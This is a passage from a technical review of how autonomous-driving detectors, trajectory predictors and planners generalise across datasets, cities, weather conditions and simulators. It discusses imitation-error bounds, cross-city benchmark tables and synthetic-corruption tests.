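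In self-training, the detector labels the new images itself, and the developer trains it further on the labels it is most confident about, called pseudo-labels. This can reinforce the detector's original errors. If a KITTI detector drew boxes that were too short for American cars, the next round of training would treat those boxes as correct. If it had learned to ignore small cars, the pseudo-labels would omit them too.

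Many detectors first propose regions that might contain an object and then classify each region. If the proposals in a new city cover only 70 percent of pedestrians, a better classifier cannot raise recall above 70 percent. Deshmukh and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the stages separately: how many real objects the proposals cover, how well the detector classifies objects when given the true boxes, how accurately it places its own boxes, and whether its confidence matches how often it is right.

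As Chakraborty and colleagues argue, a score measured after adaptation reflects both a model's robustness and the benefit of having had data from the target dataset. That may be the relevant score for robotaxis in one mapped city. A manufacturer that sells cars to the public would need to freeze the model after adaptation and test it on another dataset, from which the model had received no images, labels or averages.

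## How prediction and planning carry over between datasets and cities

A planner that knew the exact position of every car and pedestrian could still drive badly in a new city. It would not be affected by differences in cameras or lidar, but the road layout would be different, and a planner trained in a city with a regular street grid may never have entered a roundabout. People also drive differently from place to place. Drivers might turn left through a four-second gap in oncoming traffic in one city but wait in another. The same situation then leads to different outcomes, which is called concept shift.

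Planners also face the drift seen in closed-loop tests, where their own actions lead them into unfamiliar situations even on familiar streets.

### How imitation errors compound

Developers train many learned planners to imitate the actions of human drivers in recordings. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the total penalty for small imitation errors can grow with the square of the length of the drive.

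A drive can be divided into T decisions, each with a penalty between 0, for good driving, and 1, for the worst. This analysis assumes that the human expert always does the same thing in the same situation. In the situations that arise while the expert drives, the planner chooses a different action from the expert's at step t with probability ε_t. The average of ε_t over the drive is ε, which an open-loop test on recordings can estimate.

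Until its first error, the planner has done exactly what the expert would have done, so its situation still resembles those in the recordings. The probability that the first error happens at step t is therefore at most ε_t. After that, the planner may be in situations it never trained on. In the worst case it doesn't recover, and all T − t + 1 steps from the error to the end cost 1. The expected extra cost, compared with the expert, is at most

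Σ ε_t (T − t + 1) ≤ T Σ ε_t = εT²

If the error rate is the same at every step, the sum on the left is εT(T + 1)/2, about half as large.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed DAgger (dataset aggregation), a training method that can avoid this growth. The developer first trains the planner on the expert's drives, then lets the planner drive. The expert states the right action for each situation the planner reached. The developer adds these situations and actions to the training data, trains the planner again and repeats the process.

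Now let ε be the planner's error rate in the situations that it reaches itself, and let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. We can compare the planner with the expert by replacing the expert with the planner one step at a time. Each replacement adds at most u times the probability of an error at that step, so all T replacements add at most uTε.

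Suppose a planner makes ten decisions a second for one minute, so T = 600, and errs once in 10,000 decisions. If it never recovers from an error, the expected number of wrong steps is at most 0.0001 × 600 × 601 / 2, or about 18. In this case, 6 percent of drives contain an error, and those drives go wrong for half a minute on average. If the expert could recover from any error after 20 wrong steps, the bound would be 20 × 600 × 0.0001 = 1.2 steps. Doubling the length of the drive raises the first bound to about 72 steps and the second to 2.4.

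The comparison slightly favours DAgger because it uses the same ε for the error rate on recordings and the error rate in situations the planner itself creates. An error rate of 1 in 10,000 on recordings does not imply the same rate in those situations, which only a closed-loop test can measure. The linear bound also requires that errors be recoverable. If a planner pulls out in front of a lorry, even an expert may be unable to prevent a crash, so u can be as large as T, and the bound is again εT². *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, without further assumptions, no learning method can avoid quadratic growth, even if it can query the expert. Both bounds describe the worst case, however, whereas real cars routinely drift a few centimetres off centre and steer back.

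DAgger remains a standard remedy in robotics, according to *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026). But it is hard to apply to recorded traffic, because nobody can ask the original driver what to do in a situation that never happened (Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, *Shift & Drift*, 2026). Developers can instead shift the car's position in the recordings and train the planner to return to the lane. They can also train the planner in simulation with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for driving well.

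### Pedestrian crossings and lane changes

A car approaching someone at the kerb has to estimate whether that person is about to cross. *Assessing Cross-dataset Generalization of Pedestrian Crossing Predictors* (Gesnouin, Pechberti and colleagues, 2022) tested eleven models for this task, from plain image classifiers to networks that combine images, body pose and position. It used PIE, which has six hours of continuous video, and two versions of JAAD, a collection of 346 clips. The smaller JAAD version contains mostly people who intend to cross.

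The share of pedestrians who cross is 28 percent in PIE, 19 percent in the full version of JAAD and 62 percent in the smaller one. Gesnouin and colleagues compensated for this label shift by giving the rarer class more weight in training. For each test set, they changed only the training set, so a harder test can't explain the drops in performance they found.

All eleven models did worse when trained on one dataset and tested on the other. Some did worse than a random guess based on how often pedestrians cross. No model was clearly best across the dataset changes. General video classifiers did about as well as the specialised crossing predictors, which had beaten them on a single dataset. The usual rankings are therefore a weak guide to how a model will perform elsewhere.

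The researchers attribute the drops to overfitting. Ordinary overfitting is quite plausible, since each of the larger datasets has only about 500 crossing pedestrians, but the researchers had no fresh sample from the same source and so could not distinguish it from a failure to transfer.

A planner also needs a reliable measure of confidence in each forecast. Gesnouin and colleagues measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. After they corrected one video classifier's confidence on held-out data, the gap was 3.7 percentage points on the full version of JAAD. When they averaged three copies of the model, each trained on a different dataset, the gap was 14.2 points. Pretraining on a million sports videos improved both accuracy and calibration.

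Lane-change prediction on highways has the same weakness, although highways are more uniform than city streets. Models for this task have failed to generalise as expected between two widely used public datasets of highway driving whose distributions differ.

### Vehicle paths across datasets and cities

*UniTraj* (Feng, Bahari and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger comparison of models that predict where vehicles will go. It converts nuScenes, Argoverse 2 and Waymo's motion data to one format, with the same map resolution, two seconds of past movement and six seconds to predict. This removes many technical differences between the datasets but leaves the original teams' labelling errors.

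The table gives the results for MTR, a model with 60 million parameters that won Waymo's prediction challenge in 2022. Each model predicts six paths. The score is the final displacement error, in metres, of the closest path, plus a penalty of (1 − p)², where p is the probability the model gave to that path. Lower scores are better.

| Training data | Training paths | Tested on nuScenes | Tested on Argoverse 2 | Tested on Waymo |
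|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 32,000 | 2.86 | 4.50 | 7.38 |
| Argoverse 2 | 180,000 | 3.72 | 2.08 | 4.68 |
| Waymo | 1,800,000 | 3.10 | 3.63 | 2.13 |
| All three | 2,012,000 | 2.27 | 1.99 | 2.13 |

Every model trained on only one dataset did best on that dataset. On Waymo, the model trained on nuScenes had more than three times the error of the model trained on Waymo. The pattern was the same for two other designs.

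To test whether location matters separately from the choice of dataset, Feng and colleagues trained AutoBot, a much smaller model, on 10,000 samples from each of three cities in nuPlan.

| Trained on | Pittsburgh | Boston | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Boston | 4.1 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Singapore | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.1 |

The Singapore model had the worst average, which the researchers attribute to traffic driving on the left. That can't be the whole explanation, because the Boston model did worse in Pittsburgh, where traffic keeps to the right, than in Singapore. Transfer also depended on direction. The Pittsburgh model did 0.5 worse in Boston than a model trained there, while the Boston model did 1.7 worse in Pittsburgh than a model trained there. Developers can't use the apparent similarity of two cities to predict how well a model will transfer between them.

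### Holding out unusual traffic

Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, kept to a single dataset and chose what to hold out. They took about 45,000 scenarios from Waymo's motion data and set aside 15 percent for testing in three ways:

- The scenarios with the most road users who were irrelevant to the car's behaviour. The researchers deleted these road users before the test, which ideally should not affect a prediction.
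- The scenarios with the highest safety scores, where other road users' paths came into conflict with the car's.
- Scenarios with unusual road maps, mostly long, straight corridors.

A random split of the data served as a control. The table gives the change in final displacement error between the validation scenarios, which resembled the training data, and the held-out test scenarios.

| Model | Parameters | Random split | Irrelevant road users | Safety-critical | Unusual maps |
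|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own path only | 0.6 million | +1.2% | +12.3% | +3.0% | −4.6% |
| AutoBot | 1.5 million | −0.7% | +27.4% | +21.2% | +36.6% |
| SceneTransformer | 7.6 million | +1.3% | +23.2% | +8.1% | +17.5% |
| Wayformer | 15.1 million | +0.9% | +21.3% | +11.5% | +8.0% |
| MTR (reduced) | 27.2 million | +0.2% | +21.3% | +10.6% | +7.6% |

No model was trained on the target data for comparison, so some of the increases in error may come from harder scenarios. The simplest model's only input is the car's own past movement, so deleting other road users can't affect it. Its error still rose by 12.3 percent in the first test, so roughly half of the other models' increase may be unrelated to the deletion. On the unusual maps, the simplest model's error fell, which suggests that these roads were easier. All four larger models did worse there, and failure to transfer is the more likely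 explanation.

Navarro and colleagues score models on quality (how far a model outperforms the simplest one) and stability (how well it keeps its performance from the random split). The two rankings are nearly opposite. The simplest model was the most stable and by far the least accurate, so a requirement that limited only the percentage drop in performance would favour a poor predictor.

Displacement error also understated the problem in the safety-critical scenarios. The four larger models' final errors rose by 8 to 21 percent, but the share of scenarios in which a predicted path ran into another road user rose by 21 to 45 percent. Navarro and colleagues trained each model only once per test, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

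### Planning on new road layouts

Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, ran an early test of planners in the CARLA simulator. They trained several imitation planners in one town and tested them on roundabouts, hills and turns that were not right angles, none of which the training town had. Two earlier planners that had succeeded almost every time in a second, similar town completed only 8 and 20 percent of the roundabout trials.

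One planner failed every roundabout trial and 97 percent of the unusual turns even though it received the simulator's exact record of its surroundings instead of camera images, so better perception would not have helped.

Filos and colleagues' own planner used several models trained on the same data. For each candidate path y, it took the lowest likelihood that any of the models gave it, and then chose the path for which this value was highest:

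y* = argmax_y min_k log q_k(y | x)

Here q_k(y | x) is the likelihood, according to model k, that the expert would drive path y in scene x. If the models disagree about a path, at least one of them gives it a low score, so the planner avoids it. This method raised success to 87 percent on the unusual turns and 42 percent on roundabouts. Even the best planner in the experiment failed most roundabouts, though each planner had only 50 trials.

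### From Singapore to Boston

For end-to-end models, a new city changes the images as well as the roads. *CityGen* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained UniAD on the Singapore part of nuScenes and tested it on the Boston part. The average distance between its planned path and the human driver's was 1.045 metres, compared with 0.871 metres for a version trained on both cities. Its planned paths collided with recorded road users in 0.442 percent of cases, compared with 0.373 percent for the version trained on both.

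The 20 percent increase in planning error looks modest compared with the perception results. A separate model that maps the road from camera images scored 76.0 when trained on data from both cities and 43.5 when trained on data from Singapore alone. The planning increase may be smaller partly because planning was tested open-loop on nuScenes, where a planner can score well by extrapolating the car's own motion.

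The reference's training set included Boston and was also more than twice as large, with 28,130 samples against 12,435 from Singapore alone. Some of the gap would probably remain even if all the extra samples had come from Singapore.

Qian and colleagues then generated artificial images of Singapore's streets in the visual style of Boston, guided by unlabelled Boston video, and added them to the training data. They reported that the planning error fell to 0.984 metres and the collision rate to 0.350 percent, below that of the reference. When they halved the real training data, the planning error rose to 1.116 metres but the collision rate fell to 0.333 percent. Less data seems unlikely to have made the planner safer, so these small differences in collision rate are probably noise.

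### Five planners in five cities

In the most informative recent test, Canevaro and colleagues ran five planners developed on nuPlan in closed loop, without retraining, in 1,182 scenarios from San Francisco and four German cities. Drones had recorded the traffic from above, so parked vehicles did not hide other road users. The planners received positions and maps instead of images, so the main changes were in road layout, driving habits and dense crowds of pedestrians and cyclists.

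PDM-Closed follows hand-written rules. PlanTF, PLUTO and Diffusion Planner imitate human drivers, though PLUTO also checks its plans against rules. CaRL was trained with reinforcement learning. The scores below run from 0 to 100. The last two columns cover replayed traffic in the new cities, and progress is relative to the human driver's.

| Planner | nuPlan, replayed traffic | New cities, replayed traffic | New cities, reacting traffic | No at-fault collision | Progress |
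|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human recording | 96.4 | 90.7 | 71.6 | 100% | 99% |
| CaRL | 93.9 | 72.6 | 70.3 | 89.3% | 83% |
| PDM-Closed | 92.8 | 48.1 | 50.0 | 89.3% | 50% |
| Diffusion Planner | 89.9 | 37.5 | 49.4 | 78.9% | 49% |
| PLUTO | 92.9 | 36.7 | 63.0 | 89.0% | 39% |
| PlanTF | 84.3 | 34.0 | 49.4 | 86.0% | 36% |

On nuPlan, four of the five planners scored within about four points of one another. In the new cities, with replayed traffic, the rule-based planner did better than all three imitation planners but much worse than CaRL. With reactive traffic, PLUTO, one of the imitation planners, scored 13 points higher than the rule-based planner.

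CaRL's main advantage was that it made more progress along its route. In replayed traffic, CaRL and PDM-Closed avoided at-fault collisions equally often. In reactive traffic, CaRL had at-fault collisions in 15.6 percent of scenarios and PDM-Closed in 9.9 percent, but PDM-Closed covered much less of its route, and the two rates are about the same relative to progress. A passenger would probably prefer CaRL, but these results don't show that it is safer.

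One city also has a large influence on the totals. Sindelfingen, near Stuttgart, supplies 490 of the scenarios, and CaRL scored 73.5 there while PDM-Closed scored 27.2. Across the other four cities, CaRL's lead over PDM-Closed shrinks from 24.5 points to about 9, and in Munich the two scored almost the same. PLUTO scored 62.0 in Berlin but 11.9 in Sindelfingen, so an average over new cities can hide very poor performance in one of them.

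Canevaro and colleagues relaxed several scoring limits for these scenarios. For example, a car could leave the drivable area by 3 metres instead of 0.3 before failing. Under the original limits, the human drivers had scored only 65. The nuPlan scores and the new ones are therefore not quite comparable, and the planners' performance may have dropped more than the table suggests. The human score is high partly because the team had also discarded scenarios in which the recorded driver broke the main rules.

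*G2DP* (2026), which introduces another planner trained on nuPlan, also uses these drone recordings but selects 411 scenarios, so results from the two selections are not directly comparable.

### Disturbances during driving

Canevaro and colleagues also tested compounding errors directly, by adding random disturbances to each planner's acceleration and steering commands. In one version the disturbance was independent at every step. In the other it persisted for about half a second, as a gust of wind might, and followed

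x_{k+1} = x_k − θ x_k Δt + σ √Δt z_k

where x_k is the disturbance at step k, Δt the length of a step and z_k a standard normal random number. The constant θ = 2 per second pulls the disturbance back towards zero, and σ sets its strength.

At the highest setting on nuPlan, with replayed traffic, the scores were as follows.

| Planner | No disturbance | Independent | Persistent |
|---|---|---|---|
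| CaRL | 93.9 | 88.4 | 87.1 |
| PDM-Closed | 92.8 | 76.5 | 70.5 |
| PLUTO | 92.9 | 67.9 | 63.4 |
| Diffusion Planner | 89.9 | 63.4 | 52.9 |
| PlanTF | 84.3 | 52.0 | 42.7 |

The persistent disturbance did more harm even though it was smaller. With θ = 2, its typical size is σ/√(2θ), or half that of the independent disturbance with the same σ. But its successive errors push the car in the same direction instead of partly cancelling out. In one example, the car driven by Diffusion Planner drifted out of its lane over several seconds and crossed into oncoming traffic.

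The three imitation planners lost the most, as expected from the theory of compounding errors, even though their training data included displaced starting positions. CaRL's training included recovering from its own random actions, which probably helped. But its training reward also closely resembles the test score, and the researchers say they can't yet separate the two effects. PDM-Closed's objective matches the score too, yet it lost 22 points, so a matching objective alone doesn't explain CaRL's result.

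### Whether scale solves transfer

The public experiments partly support Nebot and Berrio Perez's expectation that models trained on whole fleets will handle unfamiliar situations better. In Feng and colleagues' tests, adding the Waymo and Argoverse 2 data to nuScenes cut MTR's error on nuScenes by 21 percent, and MTR ranked first on that dataset's public leaderboard at the time. The smaller AutoBot, with 1.5 million parameters, improved by only 9 percent, so larger models may benefit more from extra data. Of the four main designs in Navarro and colleagues' tests, the largest was the most stable and the smallest was the least stable, but stability did not increase with size between the middle two.

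However, the combined training data included nuScenes itself, so the result shows that data from elsewhere helps a model that already has local data, not that the model would perform well in an unseen place.

Feng and colleagues trained AutoBot on different amounts of Waymo data and tested it on nuScenes. Its error was 4.42 with 30,000 training paths and 3.73 with 1.8 million. Training on just 30,000 paths from nuScenes gave an error of 3.38, so a small local sample was more useful than sixty times as much data from elsewhere. When the training sets were the same size, the Waymo data produced the lowest average error across the three datasets, probably because it is more varied, with about twice the share of turns and fewer easy cases.

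A model trained on a commercial fleet's data might transfer far better than AutoBot, and these results don't settle whether it would. The public datasets that Feng and colleagues assembled total 1,337 hours of driving. At half a million trips a week, Waymo's cars drive that much in under three hours if trips average ten minutes.

A developer's own report of success in a new city is hard to compare with these experiments unless it states what data the model was trained on. Customers' cars may have recorded the city's streets long before the official launch. If the system was supervised, the human driver may also have corrected errors that a closed-loop test would count.

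More data also helped much less with the hardest cases. Feng and colleagues sorted the nuScenes test paths by how far each vehicle ended up from the position predicted by a simple extrapolation of its motion. When MTR trained on all three datasets instead of nuScenes alone, its error fell from 4.52 to 2.97 on paths of medium difficulty. On the hardest paths, where a vehicle's earlier movement gave little sign of what it would do, the error fell only from 4.25 to 4.20.

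## Tests that change one condition at a time

When Canevaro and colleagues moved five planners from nuPlan to new cities, the road layouts, driving habits and pedestrian crowds all changed together, so the scores don't show which change made the planners do worse. Datasets recorded in bad weather have the same weakness. Dong, Kang and colleagues point out in *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving* (2023) that these datasets come from different cities, vehicles and sensors than the large training datasets. If a detector trained in Phoenix fails on snowy recordings from Canada, the cause may be the snow, the streets or the lidar. To find the cause, a tester has to change one condition and keep the others fixed.

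### Ways to isolate a condition

A simulator gives the tester the most control. The tester can run the same route twice with the same traffic and add rain only on the second run, but in most simulators the streets are artificial too.

Synthetic corruption alters a real recording. For example, a program can add fog to the camera image and remove or scatter lidar points as fog would. The original labels remain valid because the cars haven't moved. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) applied 15 types of image corruption to Cityscapes and other datasets, and advised against training on those corruptions so that the test would measure robustness to ones a model had not seen.

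A tester can also sort real recordings by condition, which avoids artificial weather. *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) reports that, on nuScenes, a camera-based detector trained only on daytime drives scored 0.387 by day and 0.085 at night. But night drives may differ in traffic and route as well as light, and without a detector trained on night drives for comparison, one can't tell how much of the drop comes from the night test being harder. Condition labels can also be crude, since a single rain tag may cover both a light shower and a storm.

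### Five factors in a simulator

The five factors in the February 2026 study by Mallak and Maalouf each take a few values: a rural or urban scene, one of four seasons, dry weather, rain or snow, day or night, and cars or animals as the other road users. This makes 2 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 96 combinations, although some, such as snow in summer, hardly ever occur. If e is the training condition and e′ the test condition, the number of changed factors is

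k = number of factors i for which e_i ≠ e′_i

For example, k is 2 for a model trained on dry summer days in rural areas with cars and tested on dry summer nights in urban areas with cars.

The researchers tested models in closed loop in VISTA, a simulator built from real recordings. A run succeeded if the model drove for 200 steps, at 30 steps per second, without failing, for example by colliding or leaving the road. Each run therefore lasted less than seven seconds, too short to reveal errors that build up over a minute.

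The researchers compared a convolutional network, which scans the image with small filters, with a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and relates them to one another. Some versions received 16 frames instead of one. Others received image features from DINO, CLIP or BLIP-2, large networks pretrained on general image collections and kept unchanged here. All the models in the table were trained on dry rural summer days with cars. The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over the test conditions at each k.

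| Model | One change | Two changes | Three changes | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 40.9 | 40.7 | 39.2 | about 7 ms |
| Transformer | 63.3 | 56.3 | 49.4 | 17 ms |
| Transformer, 16 frames | 60.5 | 46.3 | 36.9 | 17 ms |
| Recurrent convolutional network, 16 frames | 54.0 | 45.3 | 39.4 | 17 ms |
| Transformer with DINO | 86.2 | 81.9 | 85.3 | about 40 ms |
| Transformer with CLIP | 86.9 | 84.8 | 89.2 | about 67 ms |
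| Transformer with BLIP-2 | 89.0 | 87.6 | 89.8 | 2,355 ms |

The convolutional network and the single-frame transformer succeeded in every run in the training condition, so most of the drop in their success rate came with the first change. The 16-frame models succeeded in only about 60 percent of runs in the training condition, so their success rate had less room to fall, though Mallak and Maalouf describe them as more resilient to a first change.

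Pretrained features helped far more than any other choice but made the system slower. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 33 metres while the BLIP-2 version makes one decision. The DINO and CLIP versions are much faster, but both fall slightly below the 85 percent that the researchers claim for two changes.

Success rates with pretrained features were higher with three changes than with two, but the two averages cover different conditions, so the rise doesn't mean that a third change makes driving easier. The BLIP-2 model, for example, succeeded 63.6 percent of the time on urban summer days with animals, which were in the two-change group, and 98.7 percent of the time on snowy rural days with animals, which were in the three-change group.

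### Which changes did most harm

The next table gives the average loss relative to performance in the training condition.

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| Rural to urban | 31.2% |
| Day to night | 31.0% |
| Rural to urban, day to night | 28.6% |
| Autumn to summer, day to night | 68.8% |
| Spring to summer, day to night | 81.0% |
| Spring to summer, day to night, cars to animals | 82.6% |
| Rural to urban, dry to rain, cars to animals | 22.3% |

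An urban scene or darkness alone left the model with about 69 percent of its performance. If the two effects were independent, both together would leave 0.69 × 0.69 = 48 percent, a loss of 52 percent. The measured loss was 28.6 percent, less than for either change alone. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that street lighting restores useful edges in the image. The recordings may also differ in more than setting and lighting. VISTA works from real drives, so the urban day and urban night recordings may show different streets, and one set may be easier to drive.

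Part of the 81 percent loss may reflect a weaker model rather than the change of season. The losses for spring-trained models probably come from a small transformer trained on five recordings, whereas the averages for summer-trained models include models with pretrained features.

### Changing the training set

To find out which training data makes the model most robust, Mallak and Maalouf trained the plain transformer on five recordings from each of three conditions. Its average success rate across all the test conditions was 52.4 percent after training on dry summer days, 50.9 percent after snowy winter days and 45.4 percent after dry spring days. When only one factor changed, the model succeeded in 98 percent of runs after training on snow and 65 percent after training on summer data. They recommend winter data for roads where conditions change one at a time.

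There is little evidence for this advice. A model trained on snow has few test conditions that differ from its training data by a single factor, because changing the season usually changes the weather too. Only one of the 16 conditions in the paper's most detailed results qualifies, with animals instead of cars on the same snowy rural days. This change lowered the models' performance by only about 10 percent on average, so the snow-trained model may have had an easier test.

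The paper also credits an 11.8-point gain to using 14 recordings instead of 5, but the 5 came from spring and the 14 from summer. When both sets came from summer, the gain was 4.8 points, from 52.4 to 57.2.

More varied training data seems to have helped in some conditions and hurt in others. Adding rural summer nights to the BLIP-2 model's training raised its success on urban summer days from 60.6 to 70.1 percent, but with about 100 runs per condition, a difference this large could be due to chance. Also adding urban summer days raised success on rainy urban days from 78.7 to 93.1 percent but lowered it on snowy rural days from 99.4 to 94.1 percent.

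### Gradual changes

Mallak and Maalouf treat night and rain as either present or absent, whereas on a real road dusk falls slowly and drizzle can turn into a downpour. *SHIFT* (Sun, Segu and colleagues, 2022) presents a dataset of 4,850 driving sequences with 2.5 million labelled frames, generated in the CARLA simulator. Conditions change gradually in 600 of the sequences, for example from day to night and back, and stay constant in the rest.

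The researchers trained perception models on clear daytime scenes and tested them in other conditions. Higher scores are better in the first two results columns, and lower scores are better in the last.

| Test condition | Object detection | Semantic segmentation | Depth error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 46.9 | 83.6 | 9.6 |
| Overcast | 41.1 | 79.4 | 8.9 |
| Rain | 41.3 | 54.6 | 10.3 |
| Fog | 21.0 | 62.4 | 12.0 |
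| Dawn or dusk | 37.3 | 60.8 | 19.7 |
| Night | 15.4 | 42.8 | 27.9 |

Night was the worst condition for all three tasks, but the ranking of the other conditions varied by task. Fog cut the detection score by 55 percent and rain cut it by 12 percent, while segmentation lost more in rain than in fog. A developer therefore can't use one ranking of weather severity for every module.

The gradual sequences made it possible to test models that adjust to each incoming frame without labels. As night fell, the adjusted segmentation model improved on night scenes but got worse on daytime ones. When daylight returned, it did not regain its original accuracy. The best rate of adjustment also depended on how quickly the conditions changed, which a vehicle cannot know in advance.

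Adapting a model before the drive, using unlabelled images from the new condition, had mixed results. Adapting it from day to night in small steps raised its night segmentation score from 42.8 to 47.3, while adapting it directly to night raised the score to 45.3. In fog, both methods made the model worse.

### Familiar and altered routes

SHIFT tests perception but not driving. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tests driving on 100 pairs of CARLA routes that average 219 metres in length. The routes in a pair share a location, road geometry and traffic, but one contains a standard CARLA situation and the other an altered version, such as an animal crossing the road in place of a pedestrian. The rules forbid training on any of the 17 classes of alteration.

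Pairing also makes the comparison more precise, because a difficult junction affects both routes in a pair. Suppose a model completes 79 of 100 familiar routes and 55 of their 100 altered counterparts. If the two sets of routes were unrelated, the 95 percent margin of error on the 24-point difference would be 12.6 points. If the model failed every altered route whose familiar counterpart it had also failed, the margin would be 8.4 points.

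The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Main input | Familiar | Altered | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1 | 31.4 | −19.7% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3 | 27.6 | −24.0% |
| Orion | Six cameras | 52.0 | 46.0 | −11.5% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7 | 56.7 | −19.8% |
| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3 | 55.0 | −30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5 | 61.1 | −22.2% |
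| PlanT 2.0 | Exact object positions | 85.0 | 58.0 | −31.8% |
| Rule-based expert | Exact simulator data | 97.0 | 95.3 | −1.8% |

All seven learned models did worse on the altered routes, by 22.8 percent on average. The expert's result shows that a vehicle can complete nearly all of these routes. But the researchers had extended the expert to handle the new situations, so its result isn't evidence that hand-written rules generalise better.

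For the four strongest learned models, the size of the drop depended on what the situation required. On a measure that combines success with CARLA's driving score, they lost 7.2 percent when they had to slow down or stop for something that looked unfamiliar, 33.6 percent when they had to steer around it, and 53.6 percent when they had to do something rare in their training, such as waiting at a completely blocked road or following pedestrians walking in the lane. Most still drove well when the additions were harmless, such as a crowd standing on the pavement.

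Some collisions show what the models had learned to rely on, and better detection alone would not have prevented them. PlanT 2.0 receives the exact position of every object, yet its score at a construction site fell from 100 to 0 when the researchers removed the traffic cones and left the large warning sign. TransFuser++'s score fell from 33 to 0 when they removed the sign. At a blocked road, TransFuser++ detected a vehicle ahead but planned to continue at full speed.

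The choice of factors matters, since none of the five in the VISTA experiments would have exposed this reliance on cones and signs. They also left out floods and school buses, which both featured in Waymo's recalls. Testing everything is impossible, since ten more yes-or-no factors would raise the number of combinations from 96 to 98,304. *Fail2Drive* includes some very unusual cases, such as a wall printed with a picture of a road, so its average can't be used to estimate how often a car would fail in traffic.

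### From simulation to the street

A simulator can make a driving system look safer or less safe than it is. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a survey, describes how a simulator that is easier to drive in than the real world creates false confidence by failing to expose real faults. Failures found in simulation may also transfer only partly to the physical vehicle.

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compares tests in software alone, tests that include a real vehicle, mixed-reality tests and full real-world tests. The tests differed in how the vehicle carried out commands, what its sensors perceived and how it behaved, so the gap between simulation and reality involves more than graphics. Mixed reality made perception more realistic without making the test less safe, but some failures seen in one kind of test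 still did not appear in another. Regulators accordingly have their own criteria for when a simulation is credible enough to count as evidence.

Sun and colleagues compared SHIFT with real images from BDD100K and found that the ranking of models and the general pattern of performance losses were similar. SHIFT was a less reliable guide to the size of an effect. For one segmentation model trained on clear days, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy rose from 3.3 to 64.3 percentage points in SHIFT's rain. In BDD100K's rain, the gap for the same method fell slightly, from 9.6 to 7.7 points. SHIFT's rain may be too severe, or most of the rain in BDD100K may be too light to be a hard test.

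Gerstenecker and colleagues argue that robustness in CARLA is necessary for robustness on real roads, though they accept that it is not sufficient. This is plausible for models that learned to drive in CARLA, but a model trained on real camera images could drive well on a real street and still fail in CARLA only because its graphics differ from camera images.

### Artificial corruption of real recordings

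Corrupting real recordings keeps the streets and vehicles real. Dong and colleagues designed 27 corruptions for camera images and lidar scans, each at five levels of severity, and applied them to validation data from KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo Open. They cover weather, sensor noise, motion, deformed objects and misalignment between camera and lidar. If AP_c,s is a detector's average precision under corruption c at severity s, and C is the set of corruptions, then

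AP_cor = (1/|C|) × Σ_c (1/5) × Σ_s AP_c,s

relative corruption error = (AP_clean − AP_cor) / AP_clean

Among the 24 detectors tested, those that scored higher on clean data generally also scored higher on corrupted data. Motion effects, including errors in correcting a lidar scan for the vehicle's own movement, did the most harm. Detectors that combined camera and lidar were more robust than those that used only cameras. Training on artificially varied data helped only a little.

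An average score across corruptions can hide how a detector performs in each condition. *MambaFusion* (2026) reports a mean average precision of 74.9 on clean nuScenes data and 68.5 under corruption, a relative drop of 8.5 percent. On clean data, MambaFusion scored five points higher than RoboFusion, an earlier detector that reached 69.9. Its lead shrank to 1.7 points in simulated rain and 0.8 in strong sunlight, and it fell behind by 0.5 points in fog and 1.9 in snow.

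AP_cor also gives every corruption the same weight, so snow counts as much for a car in Phoenix as for one in Boston. An operator could instead weight each corruption by how often that condition occurs locally, if the artificial corruptions were good enough substitutes for the real conditions.

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader et al., 2025) compares how segmentation models trained on Cityscapes score on synthetically corrupted Cityscapes images and on ACDC, a dataset of similar places photographed in real fog, rain, snow and darkness.

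| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation between scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 corruptions | ACDC overall | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Changed brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Synthetic corruptions are a less reliable substitute for real fog and darkness than the researchers conclude from the overall correlation. Scores in artificial fog had a correlation of only 0.35 with scores in real fog, so they account for about 12 percent of the variation between models, and scores in artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better. Even a high correlation would show only that the models rank similarly in both conditions, and all of them could still do much worse in real snow than in artificial snow.

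### Corruption tests and transfer to another city

Evidence from other fields is divided on whether models that withstand corrupted images also transfer better to new places. *Benchmarks for Corruption Invariant Person Re-identification* (2021) measured this relation directly for models that recognise the same person in pictures from different cameras. The researchers trained the models on one dataset and tested them on another. Scores on the second dataset had a correlation of 0.97 with robustness to corruption, but only 0.22 with ordinary scores on the first.

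*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) reached a different result for image classification. Because better classifiers tend to do better on every test, the researchers removed the part of each score that ordinary accuracy could predict. After this correction, robustness to synthetic changes was at best a weak predictor of robustness to natural ones. For example, resistance to tiny, deliberately chosen pixel changes had little relation to performance on newly collected datasets. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) may partly reconcile the two findings, since it reports that some selections of corruptions predict natural robustness much better than others.

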